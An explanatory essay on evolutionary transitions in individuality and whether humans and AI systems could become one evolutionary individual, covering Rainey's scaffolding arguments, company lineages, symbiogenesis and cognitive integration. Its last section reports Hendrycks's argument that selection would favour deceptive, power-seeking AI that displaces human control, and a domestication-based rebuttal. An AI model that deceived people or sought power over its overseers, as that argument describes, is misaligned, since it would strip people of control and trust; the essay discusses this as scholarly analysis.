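# What evolutionary transitions in individuality suggest about integrating humans and AI agents

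## How independent organisms became parts of larger individuals

An evolutionary transition in individuality is a change in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes natural selection as a whole. The cells of an oak or a human descend from single-celled organisms that reproduced independently. The insects in a honeybee colony have distant ancestors that nested and bred alone. Mitochondria, which release energy from food inside nearly every plant and animal cell, descend from free-living bacteria. In each case, over many generations, the parts lost most or all of their ability to reproduce outside the whole.

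Biologists developed the theory of these transitions to explain the history of life, and a few have since applied it to artificial intelligence. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued that people and AI devices could become partners in a further transition, possibly without anyone intending it. To judge that claim, or the weaker claim that biology holds lessons for how people should work with AI systems, we need to know something about what happened in the biological cases and why they have been so rare.

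### The standard transitions

The oldest transition on the usual list joined genes. On the standard account, the first genes were separate molecules that came to share a compartment and later became linked end to end in chromosomes. Linkage slowed copying, since a long molecule takes longer to copy than a short one. But genes on one chromosome are copied together and pass to daughter cells together, so none can replicate faster than the rest and no daughter cell ends up missing one. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) describes a model in which these advantages let chromosomes spread despite the slower copying.

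Two microbes then merged to form the eukaryotic cell, from which all animals, plants and fungi are built. One was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The other was a bacterium whose descendants became the mitochondria. Some eukaryotic cells later engulfed photosynthetic organisms, which became the plastids of plants and algae. Cells formed multicellular bodies several times, including in animals, fungi, green plants, red algae and brown algae, each time because daughter cells stayed attached after division. Some insects formed eusocial colonies, in which one or a few queens do most of the breeding and workers feed and defend the brood.

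John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events together in 1995, in the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* and an article in *Nature*. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, the eukaryotic cell, sex, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies. They defined a transition mainly as a change in how organisms store and transmit information, and treated the loss of independent replication as a feature that many transitions share. Critics objected that this grouped two different kinds of event. Language, for example, changed what humans could pass on to one another, but, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes, it did not fuse free-living beings into a higher-level individual.

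Szathmáry's 2015 revision lists seven transitions. It combines the origin of chromosomes with that of the first cells, no longer lists sex separately, adds plastids, and keeps human societies with language. For each transition, it separately describes the new individual that arose and the new way of handling information that came with it, because Szathmáry considers it a strength of the theory that it covers both. Most later work on individuality considers only the new individuals. That leaves four cases that *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* calls uncontroversial: the first protocell, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular bodies and eusocial colonies.

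In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for such a transition, and many cooperative groups fail to meet one or both. First, the units must be mutually dependent, so that units that could once replicate independently can now do so only as parts of the larger unit. Second, conflict inside the larger unit must be slight enough for biologists to treat it as a single organism, with adaptations that serve its own reproduction.

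| Group | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants, higher termites | yes | yes |
| *Melipona* bees | yes | no |
| Social aphids | no | yes |
| *Dictyostelium* slime molds | no | no |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | no | no |
| Animals and their gut microbes | no | no |
| Humans | no | no |

In some groups, the members have not fully become parts of a larger individual. Slime mold cells live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only in hard times. An aphid breeder can keep breeding if an experimenter removes the soldiers. In *Melipona* bee colonies, 5 to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony can use, and the colony gains nothing from the surplus.

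All organisms depend on others in some way. A male lion, for example, needs a lioness to mate with, zebras to eat, and grass to feed the zebras. West and colleagues use this example to show that mutual dependence applies only within a defined group, and the test is whether breaking up that group would stop its members from replicating. Conflict within a group rarely disappears altogether and can vary from trait to trait. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony acts as one unit when it forages or clears refuse, but the queen and the workers are in open conflict over the proportion of males and females it raises.

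Researchers disagree about whether humans have undergone such a transition. Szathmáry counts societies with language as one, while West and colleagues judge that humans meet neither of the two conditions. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers on the question. Some of these papers identify the larger individual as the tribe with its culture, others as farming societies or the modern economy. The collection closes with the biologist Daniel McShea, who argues that no such transition has happened, is under way or is likely soon. The status of humans is therefore unsettled even before asking whether they could merge with AI systems. The stricter test, from West and colleagues, seems better for this purpose because it specifies what would count as failure. By that test, humans remain separate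 individuals who cooperate a great deal.

### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

The biologist David Queller distinguished two types of transition. A fraternal transition joins relatives of one kind, such as the cells of an animal or the bees of a colony. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners of different kinds, such as the two microbes that merged to form the complex cell. The partners in an egalitarian transition need not have equal power. Mitochondria, for example, retain only remnants of their ancestral DNA and cannot reproduce outside the cell.

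Larger individuals can form when relatives stay together or when different species join, two routes that Wilmsen and Kost (2026) call "staying together" and "coming together" in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*. Relatives are alike at first, so the early benefit comes from numbers alone (a clump of cells is harder for a predator to swallow), and specialization evolves afterward. Partners of different species already have different abilities. For example, certain marine flatworms have no digestive tract and live on what the bacteria inside their cells produce. Wilmsen and Kost add that a great many associations are partway along one of these routes and show no sign that they will ever complete it. This is often because the partners separate and find new ones in every generation, which leaves no joint line of descent for selection to act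 on.

Fraternal and egalitarian transitions also differ in how they control conflict. Szathmáry names kinship as the main control in fraternal transitions and fairness in reproduction in egalitarian ones, meaning roughly that neither partner can multiply at the other's expense. A union of humans and AI systems would be egalitarian. This makes the comparison harder, because biologists understand fraternal transitions much better. Bodies and colonies arose more often and more recently than the complex cell, and West and colleagues acknowledged that no formal theory yet specified what it takes to eliminate conflict between partners of different species.

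### What natural selection needs

To say that selection acts on a colony or a body "as a whole" is to make a definite claim, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave it its usual form. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. The members of a population differ from one another.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Those differences in reproductive success are heritable, so that the offspring of prolific parents tend to be prolific too.

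None of the three conditions requires genes or organisms. Parents and offspring may resemble each other because of genes, other material in the cell, or culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin cited test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group, who supplied RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and raw materials. When the experimenters added an inhibitor, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a mutant took 2.0, so the mutant spread. Any set of things that meets the conditions is a Darwinian population, whatever it is made of.

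Several nested levels can meet the conditions for natural selection at the same time. Bee colonies vary and found new colonies, and the bees within them and the cells within each bee also vary. Lewontin described a tumor as natural selection among the cells of a body, in which a line of fast-dividing cells crowds out the normal ones. Selection at one level may oppose selection at another. In the mold *Aspergillus*, a mutant element called *red*, found in the cell fluid, multiplies faster than the normal version and would take over inside each mold, but a mold that carries only the mutant dies. The two pressures balance, so both versions persist.

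Philosophers have found exceptions to the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that evolve even though every variant leaves the same number of offspring, because one variant breeds twice as fast. Other populations meet all three conditions but never change, because selection holds two variants in balance. The conditions are therefore useful as a first check on whether selection could act on something, but they don't reliably predict what it will do.

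Groups can become new individuals only if they differ from one another, produce new groups, and resemble the groups they came from. How they first come to do this is a puzzle, because group reproduction is a complex trait that would have to evolve through selection among groups, yet such selection seems to require groups that already reproduce. One proposed answer is scaffolding, in which outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and inherit traits before they can do so by themselves.

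### Why defection is the central problem

Even when groups reproduce as groups, a part can benefit itself, or its copies, at a cost to the whole. This behavior is called defection.

In a simple example, one group of ten has eight cooperators and two defectors, and another has two cooperators and eight defectors. Each cooperator gives up one offspring to add half an offspring to every member of its group, including itself. If *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, each cooperator leaves 5*p* offspring and each defector leaves 1 + 5*p*, because the defector receives the same help and gives up nothing.

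| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring of each defector | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 32 of 42 | 2 of 18 | 34 of 60 |
| Change in cooperators' share | 80% to 76.2% | 20% to 11.1% | 50% to 56.7% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because the mostly cooperative first group produced 42 offspring and the second only 18. Cooperators still have an incentive to defect. If one in the first group switched, it would leave 4.5 offspring instead of 4, but its group would produce 38 instead of 42.

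The overall gain depends on how unevenly the cooperators are distributed between the groups. With five in each group, every cooperator leaves 2.5 offspring and every defector 3.5, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 41.7%, even though the costs and benefits of cooperation are unchanged. A split of seven and three is still too even, and the share falls to 48.3%.

An equation that the geneticist George Price worked out around 1970 separates the two effects. Write *p* for the share of cooperators in a group, *W* for the average number of offspring per member of that group, and a bar for the average over the whole population:

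Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) / *W̄* + E(*W* × Δ*p*) / *W̄*

The covariance in the first term measures the extent to which groups with more cooperators produce more offspring. *W* is 4.2 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, with an average of 3. The covariance is 0.36, and dividing it by 3 gives +0.12. The second term averages the change in the share of cooperators inside each group, weighted by the group's output, and equals -0.16 divided by 3, or -0.053. The two terms add up to +0.067, which is the rise in the overall share of cooperators from 50% to 56.7%. If both groups have five cooperators, they do not differ, so the first term is zero and the total change is the loss inside groups, -0.083.

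Even in the favorable case, the cooperators' gain doesn't last by itself. If the two groups keep growing under the same rule and never mix, the cooperators' overall share rises to about 64% in the third generation and then starts to fall, because by then nearly everyone descends from the first group, where defectors have been gaining all along. Cooperation persists only if something keeps producing groups that differ sharply, or removes the defectors' advantage within groups.

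Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, expresses the same condition more compactly. An act that leaves the actor with *c* fewer offspring and others with *b* more will spread if *rb* > *c*. Here *r* is relatedness, which measures how much more likely than chance the actor and the recipients are to share a gene. For a population divided into groups, *r* equals the fraction of the total variation that lies between groups (counting the actor among the recipients, since a cooperator gets back a tenth of what it gives). In the example, *c* is 1, *b* is 5 and *r* is 0.09 out of 0.25, or 0.36, so *rb* is 1.8 and cooperation spreads. In the seven-and-three case, *r* is 0.16 and *rb* is only 0.8, so it does not. With five in each group, *r* is zero, so cooperation would not spread however large the benefit.

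Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, found the same dependence on relatedness in a genetic model of families. In their model, a gene variant helps its bearers compete for a larger share of the family's resources but reduces the number of offspring the family raises. Selection between families acts against the variant, and this selection is exactly twice as strong among full siblings (relatedness of one half) as among half siblings (one quarter).

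Satisfying Hamilton's rule is enough for cooperation to evolve, but not for a transition. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, applies the rule to a young insect that could either breed or help its mother. Selection favours helping if *b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(own offspring), where *b* is the number of siblings added and *c* the number of offspring forgone. If the mother mates with one male for life, both relatednesses are one half and cancel out, so selection favours whichever option produces more young. In a clone both values are 1, with the same effect. If the mother has mated with many males, the helper's siblings are mostly half siblings, and selection favours helping only when it adds more than two of them for each offspring forgone. A large enough benefit can meet that condition, but whenever the benefit fell below it, helpers would gain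 more by breeding. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit cannot make up for lower relatedness in a full transition. The record supports this, since complex bodies and obligate insect societies arose only from clones or from families with a single lifelong pair.

That record has led to a dispute over how much conflict mattered. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues, in work that Bourke reviews, that conflict played a minimal part in the origin of the transitions, because they began only where relatedness had already removed it, and devices for suppressing it came later. Bourke accepts this for the first multicellular bodies, but notes that their cells had inherited solutions to older conflicts, such as controls on genes that copy themselves around the genome. As bodies grew larger, they faced a new conflict, because more cell divisions meant more mutations that could cause cancer.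 Bourke disagrees with Boomsma about insect societies, because a daughter could gain by replacing the founding queen. They differ over whether defection had to be suppressed or was absent from the start, but neither thinks a transition can happen while defection is widespread, and common descent cannot prevent defection between unrelated partners.

Living things limit defection in several ways, and three matter most for the comparison with AI. Under shared fate, a part can leave descendants only if the whole, or its partner, does, as when an animal's genes reach the next generation through a single fertilized egg. In policing, members of a group remove the gain from defection, as when honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. In reproductive division of labor, some parts reproduce, such as a queen or the cells that form eggs and sperm, while the rest work and leave no descendants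 of their own.

### Models, instances and agents

It is less clear what the parts would be in an AI system. A model is a trained set of weights, the numbers that determine how the system responds to input. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train models at great expense, but can then copy the weights exactly at very little cost. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company may run huge numbers of instances at once, each serving a different user. An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, over many steps, and some agents start further instances to share the work. The developer normally decides when to retrain, replace or withdraw a model, but once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter them. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current language models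 as systems that persist and accumulate changes through retraining, without reproducing independently.

Integrating humans and AI agents can mean anything from reliance to merger. A person or firm may come to depend on AI agents, as lions depend on zebras. Laws, contracts and oversight may bring the aims of humans and AI agents closer while each remains separate. In the strict biological sense, a human–AI composite (a human or human organization together with its AI systems) would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as one unit. Rainey describes two arrangements that could meet this standard. In one, AI lineages that copy themselves pair with human lineages. In the other, AI passes from parents to children as part of the children's upbringing. Rainey distinguishes both from AI that only alters the conditions under which humans evolve.

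## The case that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

In 2023 Rainey described a transition between humans and AI as "imminently realizable". But today's AI systems, unlike people, do not reproduce by themselves, and no pairing of a person with an AI system has given rise to a line of similar pairings. Rainey's argument therefore depends on scaffolding, in which conditions outside the pairs supply what they lack.

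### Scaffolding in a pond and in the laboratory

Rainey illustrates scaffolding with an imaginary pond. Microbes in the water use up most of its oxygen. The surface has plenty, but a cell can stay there only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and divides until its descendants form a mat around the stem. The mat gets heavier as it grows and eventually collapses. A cell from another mat can then drift over to the empty reed and start a new mat.

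The mats now meet Lewontin's three conditions, even though the cells have no inborn ability to form groups that reproduce. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, so each can differ from the rest. Mats that last longer have more chances to send cells to empty reeds, so they tend to leave more offspring. Each new mat grows from a single cell, so it resembles the mat that cell came from.

Selection among mats then changes the cells. A line of cells that divides quickly does well inside its mat, but a fast-growing mat may collapse early. If a line divides more slowly and makes more of the sticky material that holds the mat together, its mat lasts longer and it can colonize more reeds. Rainey expects continued selection to divide the work between cells that maintain the mat and cells that disperse, and researchers have watched microbes evolve such life cycles in the laboratory.

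The mats consist of relatives, whereas humans and AI systems would be unlike partners. Rainey reports an experiment on unlike partners in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The strains differ only in that one glows green and the other red, so an even mixture looks yellow. Rogers and McConnell put equal numbers of both strains into each of 60 wells in a plate. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used the samples to start 60 new communities in a fresh plate. The other 30 left no descendants. In one treatment they chose the communities closest to an even mix, and in a control they chose at random.

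After 35 cycles the control communities were all green, because green cells grow faster. The communities chosen for their color were still yellow. Green cells grew faster in those wells too, but the wells where they increased the most left no offspring. The control communities also varied and produced new communities. They lacked only a link between a community's mix of cells and its chance of reproducing, which the covariance term in Price's equation measures.

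But the experimenters did all the selecting, so the result does not show that the even mix would have lasted once they stopped. Inheritance was also poor. A random sample of 100 cells from an evenly mixed community is typically off by about five percentage points, and the faster growth of green cells then adds to the error. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* notes that groups generally pass on their traits less faithfully than single organisms do, because their members multiply at different rates between rounds of selection. For a transition, the communities would have to restore the right mixture themselves, without anyone continuing to select them. Biologists call this step endogenization, or internalization.

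*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert, Rainey and colleagues, 2020) used a computer model to show how internalization could happen. The model simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells for 10,000 generations. Each community began with 15 cells. At the end of each generation, the 200 communities furthest from an even mix died, and offspring of the survivors replaced them. Mutations could change how fast a cell grew and how strongly it competed with cells of the other color.

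At the start, red cells grew faster, so their share rose as any mixed community grew, and each generation moved closer to all red. Evenly mixed communities survived only because a few happened to end up with that mix. After 9,000 generations, the share of red cells rose during growth if they began in the minority and fell if they began in the majority, so a community that began with too many or too few red cells grew back toward an even mix.

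The correction came from competition, because cells now grew fast enough to crowd one another before the generation ended. Blue cells had almost stopped holding back red ones, while red cells held back blue ones more strongly than before. In the model, red cells alone would level off at 1,875 per community and blue cells alone at 5,000, so the mix is even when competition from red cells holds blue cells to 1,875 too. Doulcier and colleagues then switched off selection. Communities of the original cells lost their mixture in fewer than ten generations, whereas the evolved communities kept theirs for more than 200, even with new mutations.

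A later model shows that internalization is not guaranteed. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) simulates cells that live on patches of food and either divide or leave for an empty patch. In one version, each cell had a fixed tendency to divide, which evolved when the food supply fell and changed back when it recovered. In another version, cells could divide when alone and leave when they had neighbors. This coordination evolved when patches held 20 units of food, and it remained after the supply returned to 100 only if the shortage had lasted long enough.

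This is because rich patches allowed two stable outcomes. On a scale where 0.5 means that cells ignore their neighbors and 1 means perfect coordination, populations settled at either 0.41 or 1, and cells at about 0.66 did worst. The lean period carried the population past that low point, but if it ended too soon, the population slid back. Lean conditions did not have to be widespread. In a simulated landscape that ran from rich patches to poor ones, coordination evolved in the poor patches and then spread into the rich ones.

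If human–AI pairs behave the same way, a local and temporary arrangement could have lasting effects. But this would require a stable, integrated state that people and their AI systems could settle into, and nobody has shown that one exists.

### Copying parents' AI systems to their children

Rainey applies scaffolding to people by imagining a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI system and, when they have children, to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Nothing needs to enter the human genome. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Their AI systems also vary, because each has learned from a different user, and the law would give those systems a form of reproduction and inheritance. If the AI also affected how many children people had, for example by influencing their health or choice of partner, selection would act on the person and the AI as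 a pair.

Parts of this already happen. Parents hand down phones with their apps and data still on them, and children often use their parents' subscriptions. At first the AI would depend on its human, but the human could manage without the AI. Rainey expects selection on the pair to make the dependence mutual. Similarly, if babies received all their gut microbes from their mothers at birth and picked up none later, humans and their microbes would evolve as one unit, as some insects and the bacteria inside them do. Rainey considers a merger between humans and AI much more likely than one among humans alone, because people would have strong incentives to break the rules that held a breeding group together.

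The law might not be benign. Governments and religious groups could decide what parents pass on. In an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) suggests that a party or a church might allow its followers only AI systems that support its goals.

This seems sound as a conditional argument. If such a law existed, and if differences between inherited AI systems affected how many children people had, selection would act on human–AI pairs. The doubts are about how much that selection could achieve.

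Companies replace their models within months, while a human generation lasts for decades. Rainey replies that devices and operating systems can change as often as they like, provided that parents pass on the state of the algorithms that have learned to respond to them. In today's systems, that state would be stored memories, preferences and any individual training, not the underlying model. This answer works only if the learned state survives each change of model almost intact. If a new model arrived every year and each change preserved 90% of what distinguishes one family's AI from another's, only 7% of the difference would remain after 25 years. If each change preserved 99%, 78% would remain. Updates also reach all of a company's customers at once, which makes their systems more alike. This has much the same effect as letting cells move between communities, which never happened in the red–blue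 model.

Selection would be very slow even if copying were perfect. Rogers and McConnell completed their 35 cycles in 70 days and removed half of the communities each time. Thirty-five human generations of 25 years take 875 years, and selection among families for the quality of their AI systems would surely be far weaker. If humans and AI become tightly integrated within the next few decades, it will be because of engineering, markets, law and habit, with almost no contribution from natural selection on families.

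Another objection is that people have always inherited useful objects, and a hammer, house or phone can also affect its owner's survival. Rainey accepts that the same logic applies to people and hammers, and that a society could in principle scaffold them too. On this view, AI differs because it learns from its user and responds at once, so dependence could build up much faster. This is a difference of degree, though possibly a large one.

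Language is a harder case than hammers. An earlier draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality* points out that nearly every child acquires a language and no society could do without one, yet language did not turn humans into parts of a new individual. The draft argues that this is because language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. But an AI system that multiplies only when its owner has a child also has no evolutionary interests apart from its owner's. If the explanation is right, it counts against the idea that the inherited AI in Rainey's example could become part of a new individual.

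It may be better to say that the copying law would create a Darwinian population of human–AI pairs, which is much easier to create than a new individual. The pairs would still fail West and colleagues' test of mutual dependence, because if someone erased a child's inherited AI, the child would still grow up and could have children. Rainey's argument depends on selection removing that independence later, and the only evidence that it would comes from models of microbes.

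### Which human–AI composites would reproduce

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey sets out three routes by which AI could become involved in a transition. They differ in what reproduces.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Its connection with humans | Does the composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | No, developers retrain and update it | It changes the conditions in which people live and have children | No |
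| Replicating AI | Yes, as a lineage of its own | Two lineages come to depend on each other | Yes, if the partnership becomes stable |
| Inherited AI | Only when parents pass it to children | It becomes part of a child's development | Yes |

Current language models belong to the persistent kind, and their retraining resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed. Sturdier systems may also outlast weaker ones and so have more influence on human life. According to the earlier draft, this selection can only filter existing systems and doesn't produce a line of human–AI composites in which small improvements can add up. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's reproductive success would then depend on the AI, but the composite still would not reproduce.

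Replicating AI would bring humans closest to the position of the two microbes that formed the complex cell. It would also carry the same risk, since an AI lineage that reproduces on its own could evolve interests that differ from those of its human partners. Rainey considers inherited AI, the arrangement in the copying law, the clearest candidate for what the paper calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces the new component itself instead of acquiring it from outside. Biology has no complete example, though transmissible cancers, which began as one animal's cells and now spread between animals, show that a body can give rise to a new lineage.

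In the best-known version of the argument, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) describe an AI system that extends across the world and works as a single whole but does not reproduce. Nobody would have to design all of it, because competition and economic pressure could favor systems that persist and coordinate large numbers of people. The AI system would learn from people, advise them and mediate between them, and it would probably alter its own code in response to what happened.

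In the resulting composite, humans would supply reproduction and energy, and the AI would be the center for information. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the early signs that the two biologists see. AI systems already affect who finds a partner, gets a job or wins a place in education. People train AI, which then shapes how they behave. Many people also rely on AI for memory and decisions, which could make it harder for them to manage without it. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) describes the AI's possible role as "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

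Rainey and Hochberg take the complex cell as their main precedent. Its partners probably began in a loose and perhaps hostile association, came to depend on each other, and became parts of one structure. Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that the comparison fails in one respect. The complex cell joined two lineages that had each reproduced independently, whereas AI was made by humans, which makes it more like agriculture or language.

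This concession is larger than it may appear, because agriculture and language also changed the course of human evolution without producing a new individual. Under Rainey's own later classification, an AI that does not reproduce belongs to the one route that yields no reproducing composite. Selection also needs a population. If a single AI system coordinated all of humanity, there would be only one composite, with nothing to compete against. Several rival systems, each with its own human population, would differ from one another, but they would still have to leave descendants.

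The 2025 proposal is more convincing as an account of how AI could become a scaffold. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* also reads it this way, with persistent AI in the role of the reeds. People would have built this scaffold themselves, as microbes do in some theoretical work. *Individuality Through Ecology* extends the scaffolding idea to cells that modify their surroundings, and those surroundings later become the scaffold for a multicellular individual.

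Rainey's claims have also become more cautious. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the latest paper sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognize a human–AI transition but does not predict one.

### Companies that leave descendants

Companies could provide a much faster route than families. They vary and compete, but they seldom produce new companies that resemble them, because training people and transferring an organization's structure are expensive. Schönfeldt proposes in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that AI agents could remove much of this cost. Agents that worked alongside a company's staff would learn how it operates. A new company could then start with copies of those agents and hire people for the work that still needed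 them.

Companies of this kind would vary, and each would pass its procedures on to its descendants. A company that earned too little could not found another, so those in which people and agents worked best together would found the most new companies. As people and agents specialized, each would gain more from belonging to the company than they could get outside it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* includes a version of the proposal in which portable AI systems store a company's routines, accumulated knowledge and training methods. Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas on the subject. The case for the proposal is theoretical so far, and Schönfeldt describes the results as preliminary.

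The proposal largely avoids the problem of human generations, since a company might copy itself within months. But a company that can cheaply copy its operations has little reason to set up an independent competitor and would be more likely to open a branch. Its managers would then decide which branches to copy, much as Rogers and McConnell chose among their wells. This would work as a scaffold, but for a transition, the branches would eventually have to reproduce reliably without the managers' choices, and it is hard to see why owners would allow this.

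It is also unclear in what sense the human part would be inherited. Employees' children do not inherit their parents' jobs, so each new company would recruit strangers. Wilmsen and Kost identify such reassembly in every generation as a common reason why associations between species never become individuals. Training could make new staff work as the old staff did, which may be enough for a lineage of organizations. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. But this selection would happen through hiring and would leave human lineages outside the composite. The AI and the procedures stored in it would pass from company to company, while people would be a resource that each company had to find again.

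This still makes companies the most plausible setting for the early stages of the process Rainey describes. Copying could be accurate, generations could be short, and differences between companies could strongly affect which ones survived. A population of companies might well evolve under these conditions. But to call the result a union of humans and AI, we would need a reason to count employees as parts of the company's lineage, and neither Rainey nor Schönfeldt has yet given a detailed one.

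### Symbiogenesis and shared minds

Other researchers prefer the looser idea of symbiogenesis, in which existing organisms combine to form a new kind of organism. The standard example is the origin of the complex cell. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that met on September 17 and 18, 2026, to ask whether symbiogenesis could help people think about AI. The organizers were Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Alice Guan of Google, James Evans of the University of Chicago, and Benjamin Bratton of the University of California, San Diego. Google paid part of the cost.

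Agüera y Arcas and the other organizers observe that AI systems, like living things, involve energy, learning and agency. They want an alternative to accounts in which AI either dominates humans or serves them as a tool. They think AI may become, in Evans's words, "in some sense" a part of us. They hope this view will lead to new approaches to AI safety and regulation, and some of them are seeking funds to study systems that combine human and machine intelligence.

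The frame is broader than Rainey's argument and harder to test. In its account, the institute doesn't define what would count as a new organism or explain how one would reproduce. It also gives multicellular life as an example of symbiogenesis, although multicellular bodies arose through fraternal transitions. The group was still planning its position paper in November 2026, so it may later give a more exact version. Google, which provides support, sells AI and so has an interest in the view that closer union with AI is a natural next step, though that doesn't make the idea wrong.

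"AI becomes part of us" could also mean that humans and AI come to share a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg that this is separate from whether they leave joint descendants. An oak is an evolutionary individual, but nobody thinks it remembers or plans. Conversely, a person and an AI system could think together very closely and leave nothing for their descendants to inherit.

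Shi proposes a test for the cognitive case and distinguishes five levels of integration:

1. In instrumental use, a person could stop using the AI without reorganizing any mental habits.
2. In cognitive scaffolding, the AI organizes or retrieves information, while the person sets the goals and judges the results. (Scaffolding here just means support, and has nothing to do with reproduction.)
3. In recurrent coupling, each partner's next step regularly depends on what the other has done, and the routine lasts.
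4. In partial informational integration, shared records make the later behavior of both depend on their joint history.
5. In constitutive integration, the person and the AI jointly maintain representations of events, which both can revise and which bear on many parts of the person's life.

Shi considers cognitive scaffolding common today, recurrent coupling an emerging practice, and partial informational integration possible in some systems of agents. Nobody has shown that any system reaches the fifth level. Good evidence would be a lasting exchange in which a person's recollections changed the AI's records and the AI's retrieval measurably changed what the person later remembered or inferred. The shared content would also have to carry over from one kind of task to another, such as from conversation to planning. Dependence alone would not be evidence, because a driver can be lost without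 a navigation app even though the app is only an outside aid.

Rainey's argument concerns reproduction and selection and doesn't require a shared mind, so none of this contradicts it. But even if a transition took place, the people in a family lineage with inherited AI, or in a line of AI-run companies, could go on thinking as separate persons with their own aims. Shi would leave responsibility with people and institutions, even where they depend heavily on AI, unless independent evidence showed that the AI could control its actions and respond to reasons.

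## The dispute over whether AI will evolve as a lineage of its own

An AI lineage that reproduced on its own, as in one of Rainey's three routes, could compete with humans for electricity, computers and money instead of becoming their partner. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether such a lineage is likely to arise. They agree on most of the biology but disagree, mainly about how firmly people control the copying of AI systems.

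### Hendrycks's argument and the answer from domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. Many different AI systems exist, some are more successful than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later systems. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between countries to drive this selection. A company that lets its AI make more decisions can beat a more cautious one, so people would gradually give up control. The AI systems that spread would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with few moral restraints. In nature, altruism can evolve where it helps relatives or is reciprocated, but Hendrycks doubted that either condition would protect humans from far more capable AI systems.

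The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs differ in temperament, pass some of it on, and are bred selectively. But people often kill dogs that attack humans, or refuse to breed from them, so this selection has produced many meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks showed only that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense that includes dog breeding, then drew conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

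To make the difference more exact, they use Darwinian spaces, an idea from a 2009 book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. On this view, a process can be more or less Darwinian, depending on where its population falls along several dimensions. These include how accurately members copy themselves, how far specialized parts do the reproducing, and whether small changes tend to have small effects on success. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be a marginal case. Most computer viruses fall short in a more basic way, because they spread at different rates but don't mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on.

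Boudry and Friederich find that AI differs from the clearest biological cases in several ways:

| Dimension | Clearest biological cases | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Copying errors and the mixing of genes | Unclear, but engineers design much of it |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
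| Selection | Nobody chooses | People decide what to develop and release |

They consider selection the most important of these. A population is domesticated, in their sense, if humans control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify, since most choose their own mates. AI systems qualify fully, because people decide which models to train and release, and these decisions function as a germline. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select them for how well they kill, much as some breeders selected dogs for fighting.

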